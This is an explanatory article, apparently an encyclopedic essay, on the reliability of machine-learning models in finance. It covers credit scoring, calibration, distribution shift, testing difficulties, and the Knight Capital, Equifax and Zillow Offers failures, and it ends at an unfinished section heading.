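# Reliability of Machine-Learning Models in Finance and the Risk of Unforeseen Failures

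## What learned models do in finance and how their reliability is measured

Banks, lenders, insurers and trading firms use learned models to help make many decisions, including who gets a loan, which card payments to block, what an insurance policy costs and which shares to buy. A learned model is a program that takes its behaviour from example data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. A model's reliability is how consistently it performs as intended under stated conditions and over a stated time. Model risk is the potential for harm, especially financial loss, from decisions based on a model's output.

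### From past loans to a score

A lender that wants to estimate how likely an applicant is to default starts with a file of old loans. For each loan, the file holds inputs that the lender knew on the day of the application, such as the borrower's credit score and the share of income that goes to debt payments. It also holds a label, the outcome the model learns to predict, which in this case is whether the loan defaulted. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) uses a public file of this kind from LendingClub, an American online lender. It has 134,804 loans from 2013, of which 15.6% defaulted.

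The simplest of their models is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability of default p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Fitting the model means finding the weights b. The computer starts with some weights and calculates p for every old loan. The penalty for each loan is −ln(p) if the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − p) if the borrower repaid, so a confident wrong prediction gets a large penalty. The computer then adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats the process until the average stops falling.

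Suppose (the numbers are invented) that this gives a sum of b₀ = −1.69, plus 0.03 for each percentage point of the debt ratio above 18, minus 0.01 for each credit-score point above 700. Ann applies with a debt ratio of 28% and a credit score of 670. Her sum is −1.69 + 0.30 + 0.30 = −1.09, which corresponds to a default probability of 25%. Bob, with a debt ratio of 8% and a credit score of 740, has a default probability of 8%. If the lender earns $10 on every $100 lent to someone who repays and loses $60 on every $100 lent to someone who defaults, it breaks even where 10(1 − p) = 60p, at a p of about 14.3%, so it lends to Bob but not to Ann.

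Most lenders' models are more elaborate than this. Gradient boosting adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's conduct regulator, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported uses and the next most common type of model for 10%. Lenders still fit these models to old cases, freeze them, and apply them to new ones. A frozen model returns a probability for any applicant, including one quite unlike those it was fitted to.

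### Where firms use them

Credit is the standard example of machine learning in finance, and fraud detection is probably the most frequent use. A fraud model scores a card payment while the customer waits, and the bank blocks the payment if the score is too high. Models against money laundering work more slowly, raising alerts for human investigators. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), also lists identity checks on customers who open accounts remotely. Insurers set prices using models that predict the cost of claims. Derivatives desks use models to estimate what a contract is worth and how much of the underlying asset the bank should hold as a hedge. Trading models forecast prices or returns, and a forecast only slightly better than chance can be worth a lot of money.

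Of the firms covered worldwide in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 57% were using or piloting AI for fraud detection, 54% for credit risk and underwriting, and 52% for money-laundering and identity checks. Many of these firms were still at the pilot stage, and only fraud detection and software development had relatively high rates of full deployment.

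The newest official figures for Britain come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), again a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but the regulators caution against direct comparison because the respondents and scope changed. The survey was also voluntary (Whittaker, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), so firms that use AI may have been more likely to respond.

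Much of the recent growth is in office tools. Generative AI, mainly language models that draft, summarise and write code, now makes up 56% of reported systems. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reported that firms rated only about 7% of their systems as highly material to the business, down from 16% two years earlier. The number of highly material systems still rose, but the number of less material ones grew faster. In 2024 the highly material uses were most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance, the areas that handle claims, loans and fraud.

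Firms also use agents, which are systems built on a language model that take actions through software tools, such as making a payment. Of the 105 firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% have agents, but only 2% let them act with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expect to have agents trading, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within a year, DIGIT reported. These figures don't cover other models that make decisions without a person, such as a fraud model that blocks payments by itself. In 2024, firms told the Bank of England that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, though only 2% were fully autonomous.

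### Ranking accuracy and calibration

Nobody can check a single prediction of a 25% chance of default, because it is compatible with Ann defaulting or not. Tests therefore have to use groups of loans, and they measure two separate properties.

Ranking accuracy, or AUC, is the probability that a model scores a random bad case as riskier than a random good one. For example, suppose a model gives risk scores of 0.30 and 0.12 to two loans that defaulted, and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 to three that were repaid. There are six ways to pair a defaulted loan with a repaid one. The model ranks five of these pairs correctly, and its only error is scoring a repaid loan at 0.20 and a defaulted one at 0.12. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the model separates the two groups perfectly.

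Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model puts 1,000 borrowers at 10%, about 100 of them should default.

A model can be flawless at ranking and hopeless at calibration. Here are three invented groups of 1,000 borrowers each, and a model that puts every probability at exactly half its true value:

| Group | True default probability | Model's probability | Defaults to expect | Defaults predicted |
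|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 4% | 2% | 40 | 20 |
| Medium risk | 10% | 5% | 100 | 50 |
| High risk | 24% | 12% | 240 | 120 |

Halving every predicted probability leaves the order of the borrowers unchanged, so the AUC stays at 0.70. (It is below 1, even though the ranking by risk is perfect, because chance determines which members of a group default. A modest AUC therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model is bad.) But the lender expects 190 defaults and gets 380. Worse, the high-risk group's predicted default rate falls to 12%, below the 14.3% cut-off, so the lender approves the whole group. It expects to make $1.60 on every $100 it lends them, when it should expect to lose $6.80.

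Conversely, a model that gives all 3,000 borrowers the average probability of 12.7% predicts the total correctly but is useless for choosing among them, because its AUC is 0.5.

How much each property matters depends on how the model is used. A fraud team that can review 500 alerts a day needs the 500 cases most likely to be fraud ranked first, but it doesn't need accurate probabilities. A lender that uses p to set interest rates or loss reserves needs the value of p to be accurate.

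LendingClub loan data show that a model's calibration can worsen even when its ranking of borrowers does not. Shoeibi and colleagues trained three types of model on loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016, when the recorded default rate was 23.3%. For gradient boosting, the AUC, which measures ranking, was 0.652 on 2013 loans kept out of training and 0.659 on the 2016 loans. But when the researchers sorted the 2016 loans into ten equal groups by predicted probability, the predicted and actual default rates differed by an average of between 7 and 8 percentage points. The slight rise in AUC did not reflect this error.

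Another common measure, the Brier score, misleads in the other direction. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better. For gradient boosting, it worsened from 0.127 on the 2013 loans to 0.175 on the 2016 loans. But the score also rises when defaults become more common. Predicting each year's actual default rate for every borrower would have scored 0.132 in 2013 and 0.179 in 2016, so most of the apparent worsening comes from the higher default rate.

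### Three kinds of distribution shift

The problem between 2013 and 2016 was an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The literature distinguishes three ways the joint distribution of a borrower's inputs (X) and the outcome (Y) can change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X), the chance of default for a borrower with given inputs, stays the same. For example, a lender starts advertising to students, and the new applicants have shorter credit histories. If the model estimated the chance of default correctly for such applicants, its estimates will stay correct even though the overall default rate rises. The danger is that the training data included very few of them, so the model is extrapolating.

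In prior-probability shift the overall default rate P(Y) changes, while defaulters as a group go on looking like defaulters and repayers like repayers; in symbols, P(X|Y) stays fixed. Bayes' rule then fixes what happens to each borrower:

odds of default given X = [P(X|default) / P(X|repaid)] × [P(default) / P(repaid)]

Only the last factor changes. A rise from 15.6% to 23.3% takes it from 0.185 to 0.303, so every borrower's odds rise by a factor of 1.64. Ann goes from 25% to 36% and Bob from 8% to 13%. P(Y|X) changes too, but the borrowers stay in the same order, and adding ln(1.64), about 0.50, to b₀ corrects the whole model.

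Concept shift is a change in the relation P(Y|X) that no such constant can correct. Borrowers with variable-rate loans and a debt ratio of 28% may repay comfortably while interest rates are low but default once rates rise. The model's weight on the debt ratio is then wrong, and its ranking of borrowers can fail along with its probabilities. The lender has to re-estimate the relation from new loans.

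The LendingClub pattern looks most like prior-probability shift. When Shoeibi and colleagues adjusted only the constant, the calibration gap shrank to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. Models newly trained on 2016 loans ranked other 2016 loans only slightly better than the old models did, by 0.008 to 0.016 of AUC, which is evidence against a large concept shift. The tests could have missed a small one. When the researchers introduced artificial changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, only the strongest change, which altered 9.2% of the labels, produced a clear response, and only in one type of model.

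They also don't know why the default rate rose. The public file leaves out loans that were still unresolved when it was compiled. A loan can default early, but one in good standing may take years to pay off, so a file of recent loans may contain too large a share of defaults. The rise may reflect riskier borrowers, this bias in the file, or both. They can't tell which from the data, which cover only one lender.

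### What makes finance hard

The repair that worked well on the 2016 loans used those loans' outcomes, which a lender in 2016 did not have. It can take three years to learn whether a three-year loan will be repaid. Training data is therefore always somewhat old, and a fault in the model can persist for a long time before defaults reveal it.

People also respond to the model. Fraudsters try small payments to find out what gets through, and applicants learn which answers help. In markets, the response can destroy the pattern the model found, because once enough traders act on a signal, prices adjust faster and the profit shrinks. Etchepare adds in *Taking AI Out of the Vacuum* that a model's outputs shape human decisions, which then change the data that later models learn from.

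Large losses are rare, so there is little data on the cases that matter most. If a crash has a 1% chance of happening in any year, independently of other years, a ten-year record has a 90% chance of containing none. Learned models may still do better than older ones in a crisis. A working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* (2019), examined a Chinese fintech lender in 2017, when a change in regulation squeezed credit. During the squeeze, the firm's learned model predicted losses and defaults better than traditional models did. This is evidence in favour of such models, but it covers only five months at one firm, and the learned model used unusual data as well as a different method.

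Finally, one model makes many decisions quickly. Loan officers misjudge people in different directions, so some of their errors cancel out, but a faulty model repeats the same error on every similar application. An automated system could approve 1,000 loans in an afternoon. If the lender in the table makes that many loans of $10,000 each to its high-risk group, it will expect a profit of $160,000, when the true expected result is a loss of $680,000.

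## How a model failure differs from a software bug

A software bug is a flaw in a program that makes it do something its makers did not want. Seca (2021) noted in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that a learning algorithm can be free of bugs and still produce unwanted behaviour. For example, a lending model's code may run exactly as the programmers intended while the model gives some group of borrowers the wrong probabilities because of what it learned from old loans.

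### Knight Capital and Equifax

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router followed written rules and learned nothing from data. The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

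The router still held the code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg afterward. In July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on/off flag. The new code was supposed to replace the old, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

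Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not generally read messages of that type. After the opening, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth read the flag, started Power Peg and, with no counter to stop it, kept sending orders. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and they began running Power Peg too. The router had no automatic limit that would have stopped the orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

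The fault at Equifax, a credit bureau that sells credit scores to lenders, was much harder to notice. On 17 March 2022, a code change on one of its servers made some inputs to the scores count time from a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date were a year in the past, a late payment from 18 months ago would count as six months old, and the borrower would look riskier. The scoring formulas worked as before, but on wrong inputs. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025), Equifax had put test code into a live system. The company began investigating on 22 March and fixed part of the problem on 6 April and the rest on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the state.

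According to the CFPB, Equifax's own analysis found that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax said publicly that fewer than 300,000 people had scores that shifted by 25 points or more, a figure that may include scores that were too high. It added that most scores had not shifted and that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. One big bank had wrong scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average swing of 8 points, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office. In August 2026 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement that may cover about 4 million people (ConsumerAffairs, *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors*, 2026). The final hearing is due on 22 January 2027, and Equifax denies wrongdoing.

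### What counts as correct: the test-oracle problem

For both faults, the wrong result can be compared with a correct one. An order for 500 shares should lead to trades in 500 shares. Equifax could recalculate each score with the correct date and measure the error as the difference between the two scores, which is why it could count the people affected so precisely.

Software testers call a source of correct answers a test oracle. For ordinary programs, it usually comes from the requirements. Bakkar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in the Bank of England staff paper *Software validation and artificial intelligence in finance*, described how this works for a credit system. The developers start from a broad requirement, to judge whether a customer is creditworthy, and break it into smaller steps that a tester can check individually: collect the customer's income and other details, calculate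 a probability of default by a set method, and turn that probability into a score.

A learned model replaces the set method with a relation that the computer finds in the data. Nobody can write down in advance what the relation should be, since finding it is the reason for using the model. This creates the test-oracle problem, which is that nobody can say what the right output is for most inputs. Zhang, Harman and colleagues called this problem particularly pernicious in machine learning in their 2019 survey of 144 papers, *Machine Learning Testing*. They repeated an older remark by the computer scientists Davis and Weyuker that nobody would need to write such programs if people already knew the answers.

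In practice, as Seca put it, the data has to serve as the oracle. Loan data is a poor oracle because each label arrives years late and is only a yes or a no, and applicants the lender refused have no label. The available labels may also be distorted, and then a model that reproduces the distortion passes the test. More recent work has not solved this problem, which also prevented Shoeibi and colleagues from explaining the rise in LendingClub's default rate.

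Testers can find some errors without knowing the right answers, for example by checking that an extra missed payment never improves a credit score, but such checks catch only the mistakes somebody thought to look for. Otherwise the standard has to be statistical, such as a minimum AUC or a maximum calibration gap, and somebody has to choose the number. Bakkar and colleagues observed that firms often set inconsistent thresholds for approving a model, although regulators give firmer guidance on credit risk than on uses such as pricing. One firm could therefore reject a model that another would approve on identical results. Firms could not disagree in this way about whether a router should buy 500 shares or 5 million.

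### Finding the fault and repairing it

The SEC could trace Knight's loss to one server and one missing counter, but Zhang and colleagues noted that a fault in a learned model can lie in the data, the training program, or the software library that program relies on. Errors spread easily among the three, and low accuracy is often the combined effect of several errors. After distribution shift, there may be no mistake in any of them, because the model was accurate for borrowers at the time it was trained.

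Faults in the training data are hard to find by inspecting the model. Bakkar and colleagues gave the example of an image model trained on photographs of cats, all taken on or near a couch. Its developers may not know whether it learned to recognise cats or couches. A lender could have the same problem if it sold a certain type of loan only during a boom. The model might learn that the loan type is safe, when borrowers were able to repay because of the boom. If the lender's model is made of decision trees, anyone with the file can read every tree, but there may be hundreds, and the mistake may not be in any single one.

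Model failures also tend to be harder to notice than software bugs, though bugs can be hard to notice too. A program with a bug may crash or produce an absurd result, while a credit model's estimate of 6% looks the same whether the true figure is 6% or 20%. But Equifax's wrong scores looked just like correct ones, and lenders used them for three weeks. Knight's failure was more conspicuous, but the people who received the first warnings did not read them.

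To diagnose a bug, programmers usually look for an input that reproduces it. A frozen model will give Ann, the applicant from the earlier example, the same 25% chance of default every time, but the lender needs a group of similar borrowers to tell whether 25% is wrong. Among 100 borrowers with Ann's figures, the lender should expect about 25 defaults, give or take about four, and 40 would be strong evidence of a fault. Ordinary bugs can also be hard to reproduce. At Knight, for example, an order that failed on the eighth server would have gone through correctly on any of the other seven.

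The largest practical difference is in the repair. Copying the new code to Knight's eighth server would have changed what that server did without affecting the other seven. Equifax's correction changed many scores, but each moved to the value the formula should have given. Retraining a model to fix some of its errors can also change its other outputs, and some that were correct may become wrong.

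Suppose the lender in the earlier example finds that heavily indebted borrowers default more often than its model predicts. It adds more of them to the training data and refits the model, and the weight on each percentage point of the debt ratio rises from 0.03 to 0.05. (To keep the sums simple, nothing else changes.) Ann's default probability rises from 25% to 29%, as the lender intended. But the refit also affects Carol, who has a debt ratio of only 10% and a credit score of 680. Her probability falls from 15.1% to 13.1%, below the 14.3% cut-off, so the lender now approves her. Only applicants with a debt ratio of exactly 18% keep their old probability. The lender did not set out to change its decision on Carol, and it will not know for years whether the change was an improvement.

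Repairing ordinary software can also be dangerous, as Knight found when it removed the wrong code. According to the SEC, the firm had also responded too narrowly to earlier incidents. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight made changes to prevent that error but did not consider whether its systems could send other erroneous orders.

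### How averages hide edge cases

An edge case is a rare or unusual input, or combination of inputs, on which a model's behaviour was never properly learned or tested. A rule-based program often has a separate line of code for a rare case, which a tester can see and write a test for, but nothing in a learned model identifies the case. Bakkar and colleagues pointed out that developers often test models on data very similar to the training data, so a test may never exercise some of what the model has learned.

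Even when a test does include the rare cases, the overall result can hide them. Here are three invented models, each tested on 100,000 cases, of which 500 belong to an unusual segment:

| Model | Errors in 99,500 ordinary cases | Errors in 500 unusual cases | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,975 (5%) | 25 (5%) | 5.00% |
| B | 4,975 (5%) | 200 (40%) | 5.18% |
| C | 4,776 (4.8%) | 200 (40%) | 4.98% |

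Model B's error rate on the unusual segment is eight times model A's, yet its overall error rate is only 0.18 percentage points higher. On a test of 10,000 cases, chance alone typically moves an error rate by about 0.2 points, so the difference would go unnoticed. Model C is even more misleading because it has the best overall result of the three, but a firm that replaced A with C for that reason would multiply the segment's error rate by eight. Seca warned about this kind of replacement and recommended also testing every new model on a hand-picked set of inputs.

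Some errors may also cost more than others. If a mistake costs $1,000 on an ordinary case and $50,000 on an unusual one, the 200 errors in the segment are 4% of model B's errors but cause about two-thirds of its losses.

Somebody who knew which segment to examine would find the problem at once. A test of 10,000 cases would include about 50 from the segment, and model B would get about 20 of them wrong, compared with the two or three expected at an error rate of 5%. But nobody may have thought of that segment, and checking many small groups produces false alarms. If a firm divides 10,000 cases into 200 groups of 50, and the true error rate is 5% in all of them, about eight groups will still show an error rate of 12% or more by chance. A failure as bad as model B's would stand out, but a milder one could easily be mistaken for a false alarm.

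### Equally accurate models that disagree

If two programs are written to the same complete specification and give different answers, at least one of them has a bug. Testers therefore run the same input through several versions of a program and look for differences. This inference fails for learned models, because two models can be equally accurate, have no mistakes in their code, and still disagree about particular people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) named this predictive multiplicity.

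Suppose two models each predict whether each of 10,000 applicants will default, and each model is wrong about 500. Because there are only two possible predictions, the models disagree about an applicant only when one is wrong and the other is right. The number of disagreements is therefore 1,000 minus twice the number of shared errors. It ranges from zero, if the models share all their errors, to 1,000, or 10% of applicants, if they share none.

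Marx and colleagues proved a general limit on how often two models of similar accuracy can disagree. If the best model has an error rate of R, and a competing model's error rate is at most ε higher, the two can disagree on at most 2R + ε of cases. The limit is looser when outcomes are hard to predict. At an error rate of 20%, two equally accurate models could disagree on up to 40% of cases.

The choice of model can affect even more people. In an example from the same paper, there are four groups of 25 people, and a simple linear model can get at most three of the groups right. Four models do this, each wrong about a different group. All four are 75% accurate, and any two of them disagree about 50 people. Whichever model is chosen, each of the 100 people would get a different prediction from at least one of the others.

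The researchers used an optimisation method to search for the competing model that disagreed most with the best one, using real data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best gave conflicting predictions for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one competing model gave a different prediction from the best one.

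Those are worst cases, and a firm choosing between two candidate models would be unlikely to encounter them by accident. More recent work found that typical disagreement is much milder. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 models of similar accuracy from records of prison releases in Catalonia and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78.

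The models agreed far more than the theory requires. If r of K models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Singh and Castillo used this to calculate the highest possible average disagreement. For 78 models that are each wrong about 30% of people (an illustrative figure), it is roughly 43%. The actual average was 9%, because the models mostly made the same mistakes. They disagreed mainly about people close to the cut-off, even though they gave quite different weights to the inputs.

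The two studies are compatible, since one measured the most extreme disagreement and the other the average. They also used different models. Singh and Castillo required that a worse value on any risk factor never lower a person's score, and selected models with similar error rates across groups. They think these constraints may partly explain the agreement. A lender that imposes similar constraints might also see less disagreement, but neither study used loan data, so disagreement rates for credit models could be quite different.

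The milder finding is only partly reassuring for a refused applicant near the cut-off. The refusal may still depend on which of several equally good models the lender happened to choose, and Marx and colleagues noted that competing models can give contradictory explanations for it. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models predicts. They argue for this in criminal justice, where an overestimate harms the person being assessed. A lender that did the same would approve more borderline applicants and lose money on the extra defaults.

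### How many failures are plain coding faults

Many failures in machine-learning systems are ordinary software bugs. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, examined 386 problem reports and fixes from 40 open-source systems. They classed 158 as not real bugs, most often because a user had made a mistake or the report was too vague. Of the other 228 bugs, 109 affected a machine-learning component and 119 did not.

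The most common symptom of the 109 machine-learning bugs was a crash, at 52.2%. Another 39.4% made the system do the wrong thing, which is closer to the silent failures described above. Ordinary mistakes in program logic, such as steps in the wrong order, and in configuration settings together caused about 40% of the bugs. The machine-learning bugs took somewhat more work to fix than the others, with more rounds of changes to the code.

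They defined a machine-learning bug broadly, as anything that impaired a machine-learning component. By that definition, Equifax's wrong date would count as one if a learned model produced the score, although the fault and the repair were entirely conventional.

However, the count probably understates silent failures. People report crashes because they see them, but a model that underestimates the risk of one group of borrowers may never lead to a report. The sample also contained only fixes and closed reports, and the researchers focused on faults in the programs rather than in the data. All 40 systems used deep learning, for purposes such as speech recognition and face-swapping in videos, so the proportions may not hold for a bank's gradient-boosted credit model or for the language-model tools that firms have adopted since.

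A firm whose model starts to perform badly has good reason to check the code and the inputs before it retrains anything. Changes to IT systems were the largest source of IT incidents at UK financial firms in 2018, according to regulatory figures that Bakkar and colleagues cite, and the troubles at both Knight and Equifax began with such a change. These checks are quick compared with waiting for loans to mature. Retraining on inputs with a wrong date could also make matters worse, because the new model would adapt to the error and then go wrong when somebody corrected the date.

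## Choosing the decision and the data

A firm can give a model the wrong task even when the code is sound and the inputs are accurate. Before collecting data, the firm should write down which decision the output will drive, what each kind of error costs, and which cases will and won't reach the model.

The costs determine where the cut-off should be. The earlier lender's 14.3% cut-off assumed a loss of $60 on every $100 lent to someone who defaults. If the lender took a car as security and lost only $40, the cut-off would rise to 20%. Carol's estimated default probability was 15.1%, so the lender would refuse her an unsecured loan but offer her a secured one.

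The decision also determines what the model should predict. A website that publishes home values needs an estimate of what each home is worth. A company that buys homes needs to predict how much it will resell a home for some months later if the owner accepts its offer.

The choice of test cases matters just as much. The American property website Zillow reports in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2022) that its home valuations have a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. On a $300,000 home, those errors are about $8,000 and $22,000. One likely reason for the gap is that the algorithm uses the seller's asking price once a home is listed, as Fu, Jin and Liu point out in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (2022). A company that makes an offer before the owner lists the home doesn't have that price, so including it in a test would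 leak future information.

A model doesn't always perform worse on cases unlike those it was trained on. When Shoeibi and colleagues trained gradient boosting on LendingClub's 2013 debt-consolidation loans and applied it to that year's credit-card loans, the AUC was 0.653, almost the same as on a random sample of 2013 loans. But a firm has to check the model's performance for each new use.

### The failure of Zillow Offers

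In 2018 Zillow began buying homes itself. Its Zillow Offers unit made owners quick cash offers, renovated the homes it bought, and tried to resell them within months. The real estate industry calls such companies iBuyers, and Opendoor was already one of the largest.

Zillow wanted to profit from providing a service, not from betting on house prices. On an investor call, Zillow (2021) said that the plan depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead, and that it had aimed to keep its return on homes within 2% of break-even. In the second quarter of 2021 the return was 5.8%, which was good for profits but well outside the target.

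Zillow Offers bought 9,680 homes between July and September 2021 and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut its workforce by about a quarter. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses, mainly on homes it was still due to buy. The division that contained Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax from July to September.

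The further write-down was only $93 million, because homes resold for more than the company had expected. Even so, Zillow (2022) reported an average loss before interest of $24,738, or 6.2%, on the 8,353 homes it sold in the last quarter of 2021. The division lost $881 million before tax that year.

Zillow told investors that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer had sold to it. Inman (2021) relayed an anonymous southern California employee's claim to Business Insider that the company was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked, when executives wanted 50% to 60%. Both figures could be right, because the 10% covers the unit's whole history, while the 74% seems to describe one region during the months of fastest buying. In either case, the owners' choices decided which homes Zillow bought, so those homes may have differed from the ones it had used to test its forecasts.

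### How an unbiased model can lose money on every purchase

Suppose every home in a town is worth $300,000, and a model estimates each at either $270,000 or $330,000 with equal chance, so its average error is zero. A company offers every owner the estimated price. The owners know what their homes are worth, so they refuse $270,000 and accept $330,000, and the company overpays by $30,000 on every home it buys.

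This is adverse selection, in which the people on the other side of a deal know something the company doesn't and accept mainly the deals that are bad for it. A test on past sales would miss the problem because those sales include homes the model undervalues as well as homes it overvalues.

Rising prices can also hide the problem. If prices rise by 10% before the company resells, it gets $330,000 for each home and appears to break even before costs. A buyer who had paid the fair price would have made $30,000. Once prices stop rising, the company loses $30,000 on every new purchase. It could find the problem sooner by subtracting the local price rise from its result on each home, and by checking the later sale prices of homes whose owners refused its offers. In this town, the model's estimates are 10% too high for the homes the company bought and 10% too low for the rest.

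Without selection, random errors of 10% in either direction would nearly cancel out, typically leaving an average error of about 0.1% across 10,000 purchases. With selection, the company would have to offer about 9% less than each estimate to break even, so that it paid $300,000 for the homes it overvalued. It should base its offer on what a home is worth given that the owner accepts.

Some real owners are in a hurry and will take a low offer. Suppose 50 out of 100 owners would accept either the high or the low price. The company buys from all 50, at the right price on average, and overpays 25 of the others by $30,000 each. Its average loss on the 75 homes is $10,000. If only 20 owners are in a hurry, it buys 60 homes and loses an average of $20,000 on each. The company now buys fewer homes and loses more on each, and a manager who responds to the drop in purchases by raising offers will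 make the losses worse.

### Forecasts, sellers and managers

Zillow blamed its forecasts. It told investors that they had missed in both directions, by far more than it had thought possible. The results fit that account: the unit made more than planned in the spring, lost heavily in the autumn, and then lost less than it had just predicted. But Opendoor (2021), which bought more homes in the same quarter, had much smaller write-downs:

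| July to September 2021 | Zillow Offers | Opendoor |
|---|---|---|
| Homes bought | 9,680 | 15,181 |
| Homes sold | 3,032 | 5,988 |
| Homes in stock at the end | about 10,000 | 17,164 |
| Write-down on unsold homes | $304 million | $31.6 million |
| Write-down per home in stock | about $30,000 | about $1,800 |

Opendoor made a gross profit of $202 million, but a net loss of $57 million after other costs. Its gross margin fell from 13.4% to 8.9% in one quarter, so it may have faced some of the same pressure. The comparison is rough, because the companies operated in different cities and each estimated its own resale prices. Zillow's estimates later proved too low, which inflated its write-down, but even half of that write-down would be about eight times Opendoor's per home. An unpredictable turn in the national market should have hurt both companies, so it can't explain most of the gap.

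*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for adverse selection. It found that a home's recorded features, its location and the date explained over 80% of the variation in prices when an iBuyer was involved, but 68% in other sales. Other buyers seem to use information that is hard to code, such as the view or the state of the house next door, and sellers have this information too. Zhang, Lu and Gui, in *iBuyer vs Agent*, add that iBuyers rely on what sellers report about their homes, because a fast offer leaves no time for a thorough inspection. Consistent with this, iBuyers earned their lowest returns on the homes that were hardest to price.

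Buchak and colleagues also simulated a hot market, in which a home sells in about 30 days instead of 90. Owners of good homes then had little reason to accept an iBuyer's discounted offer, and roughly 80% of the purchases the iBuyer had judged good were actually low quality. The housing market was hot in 2021. That June, the median home found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier.

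However, this is a simulation, not an analysis of the homes Zillow bought, and the researchers declined to speculate about why Zillow expanded so aggressively. They argued that iBuyers should have shrunk in such a market and that Zillow's competitors appeared to do so in late 2021. Opendoor's purchases from July to September were 79% higher than in the previous quarter, so any cut it made must have come later. Opendoor also faced selective sellers, so adverse selection can explain the gap between the two companies only if Zillow exposed itself to more of it.

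Amit Seru, one of the four researchers, thinks it did. In *Flip Flop*, he told Kiger (2021) that Zillow entered the market late, bought unusual homes that were hard to value, and bid more for standard homes than its own model's estimates.

Investors who sued Zillow made a similar accusation. According to *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), a court order that summarises their claims, Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started a programme called Project Ketchup to buy homes faster. Purchasing managers allegedly raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. In the town with the $300,000 homes, a 7% increase would raise the loss on each purchase from $30,000 to $53,100. It wouldn't win a single extra home, because the low offers would rise only to $288,900. (With errors of many sizes, it would win some.)

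An increase of that size would matter, because it would exceed Zillow's average loss per home. Zillow's homes sold for about $400,000 on average in late 2021, and 7% of that is $28,000. But 7% is the alleged maximum, and the typical increase may have been much smaller. According to Kahn (2021), *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, Bank of America reached the conclusion in the title by examining more than 300 of Zillow's homes. Those homes were still for sale, so the sample may have contained too many bad purchases. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the suit, which accused it of misleading investors. The deal still needs court approval (Bishop (2026), *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*) and would leave the claims untested at trial.

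Raised offers are the most plausible reason Zillow did so much worse than Opendoor, though the evidence is incomplete. They probably also made the other problems worse, because paying more is most dangerous when sellers are selective, and a forecast of rising prices makes a high offer look safe. If the allegation is true, the prices Zillow paid were not the model's outputs, so testing the model alone could not have predicted the losses.

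### Refused applicants leave no label

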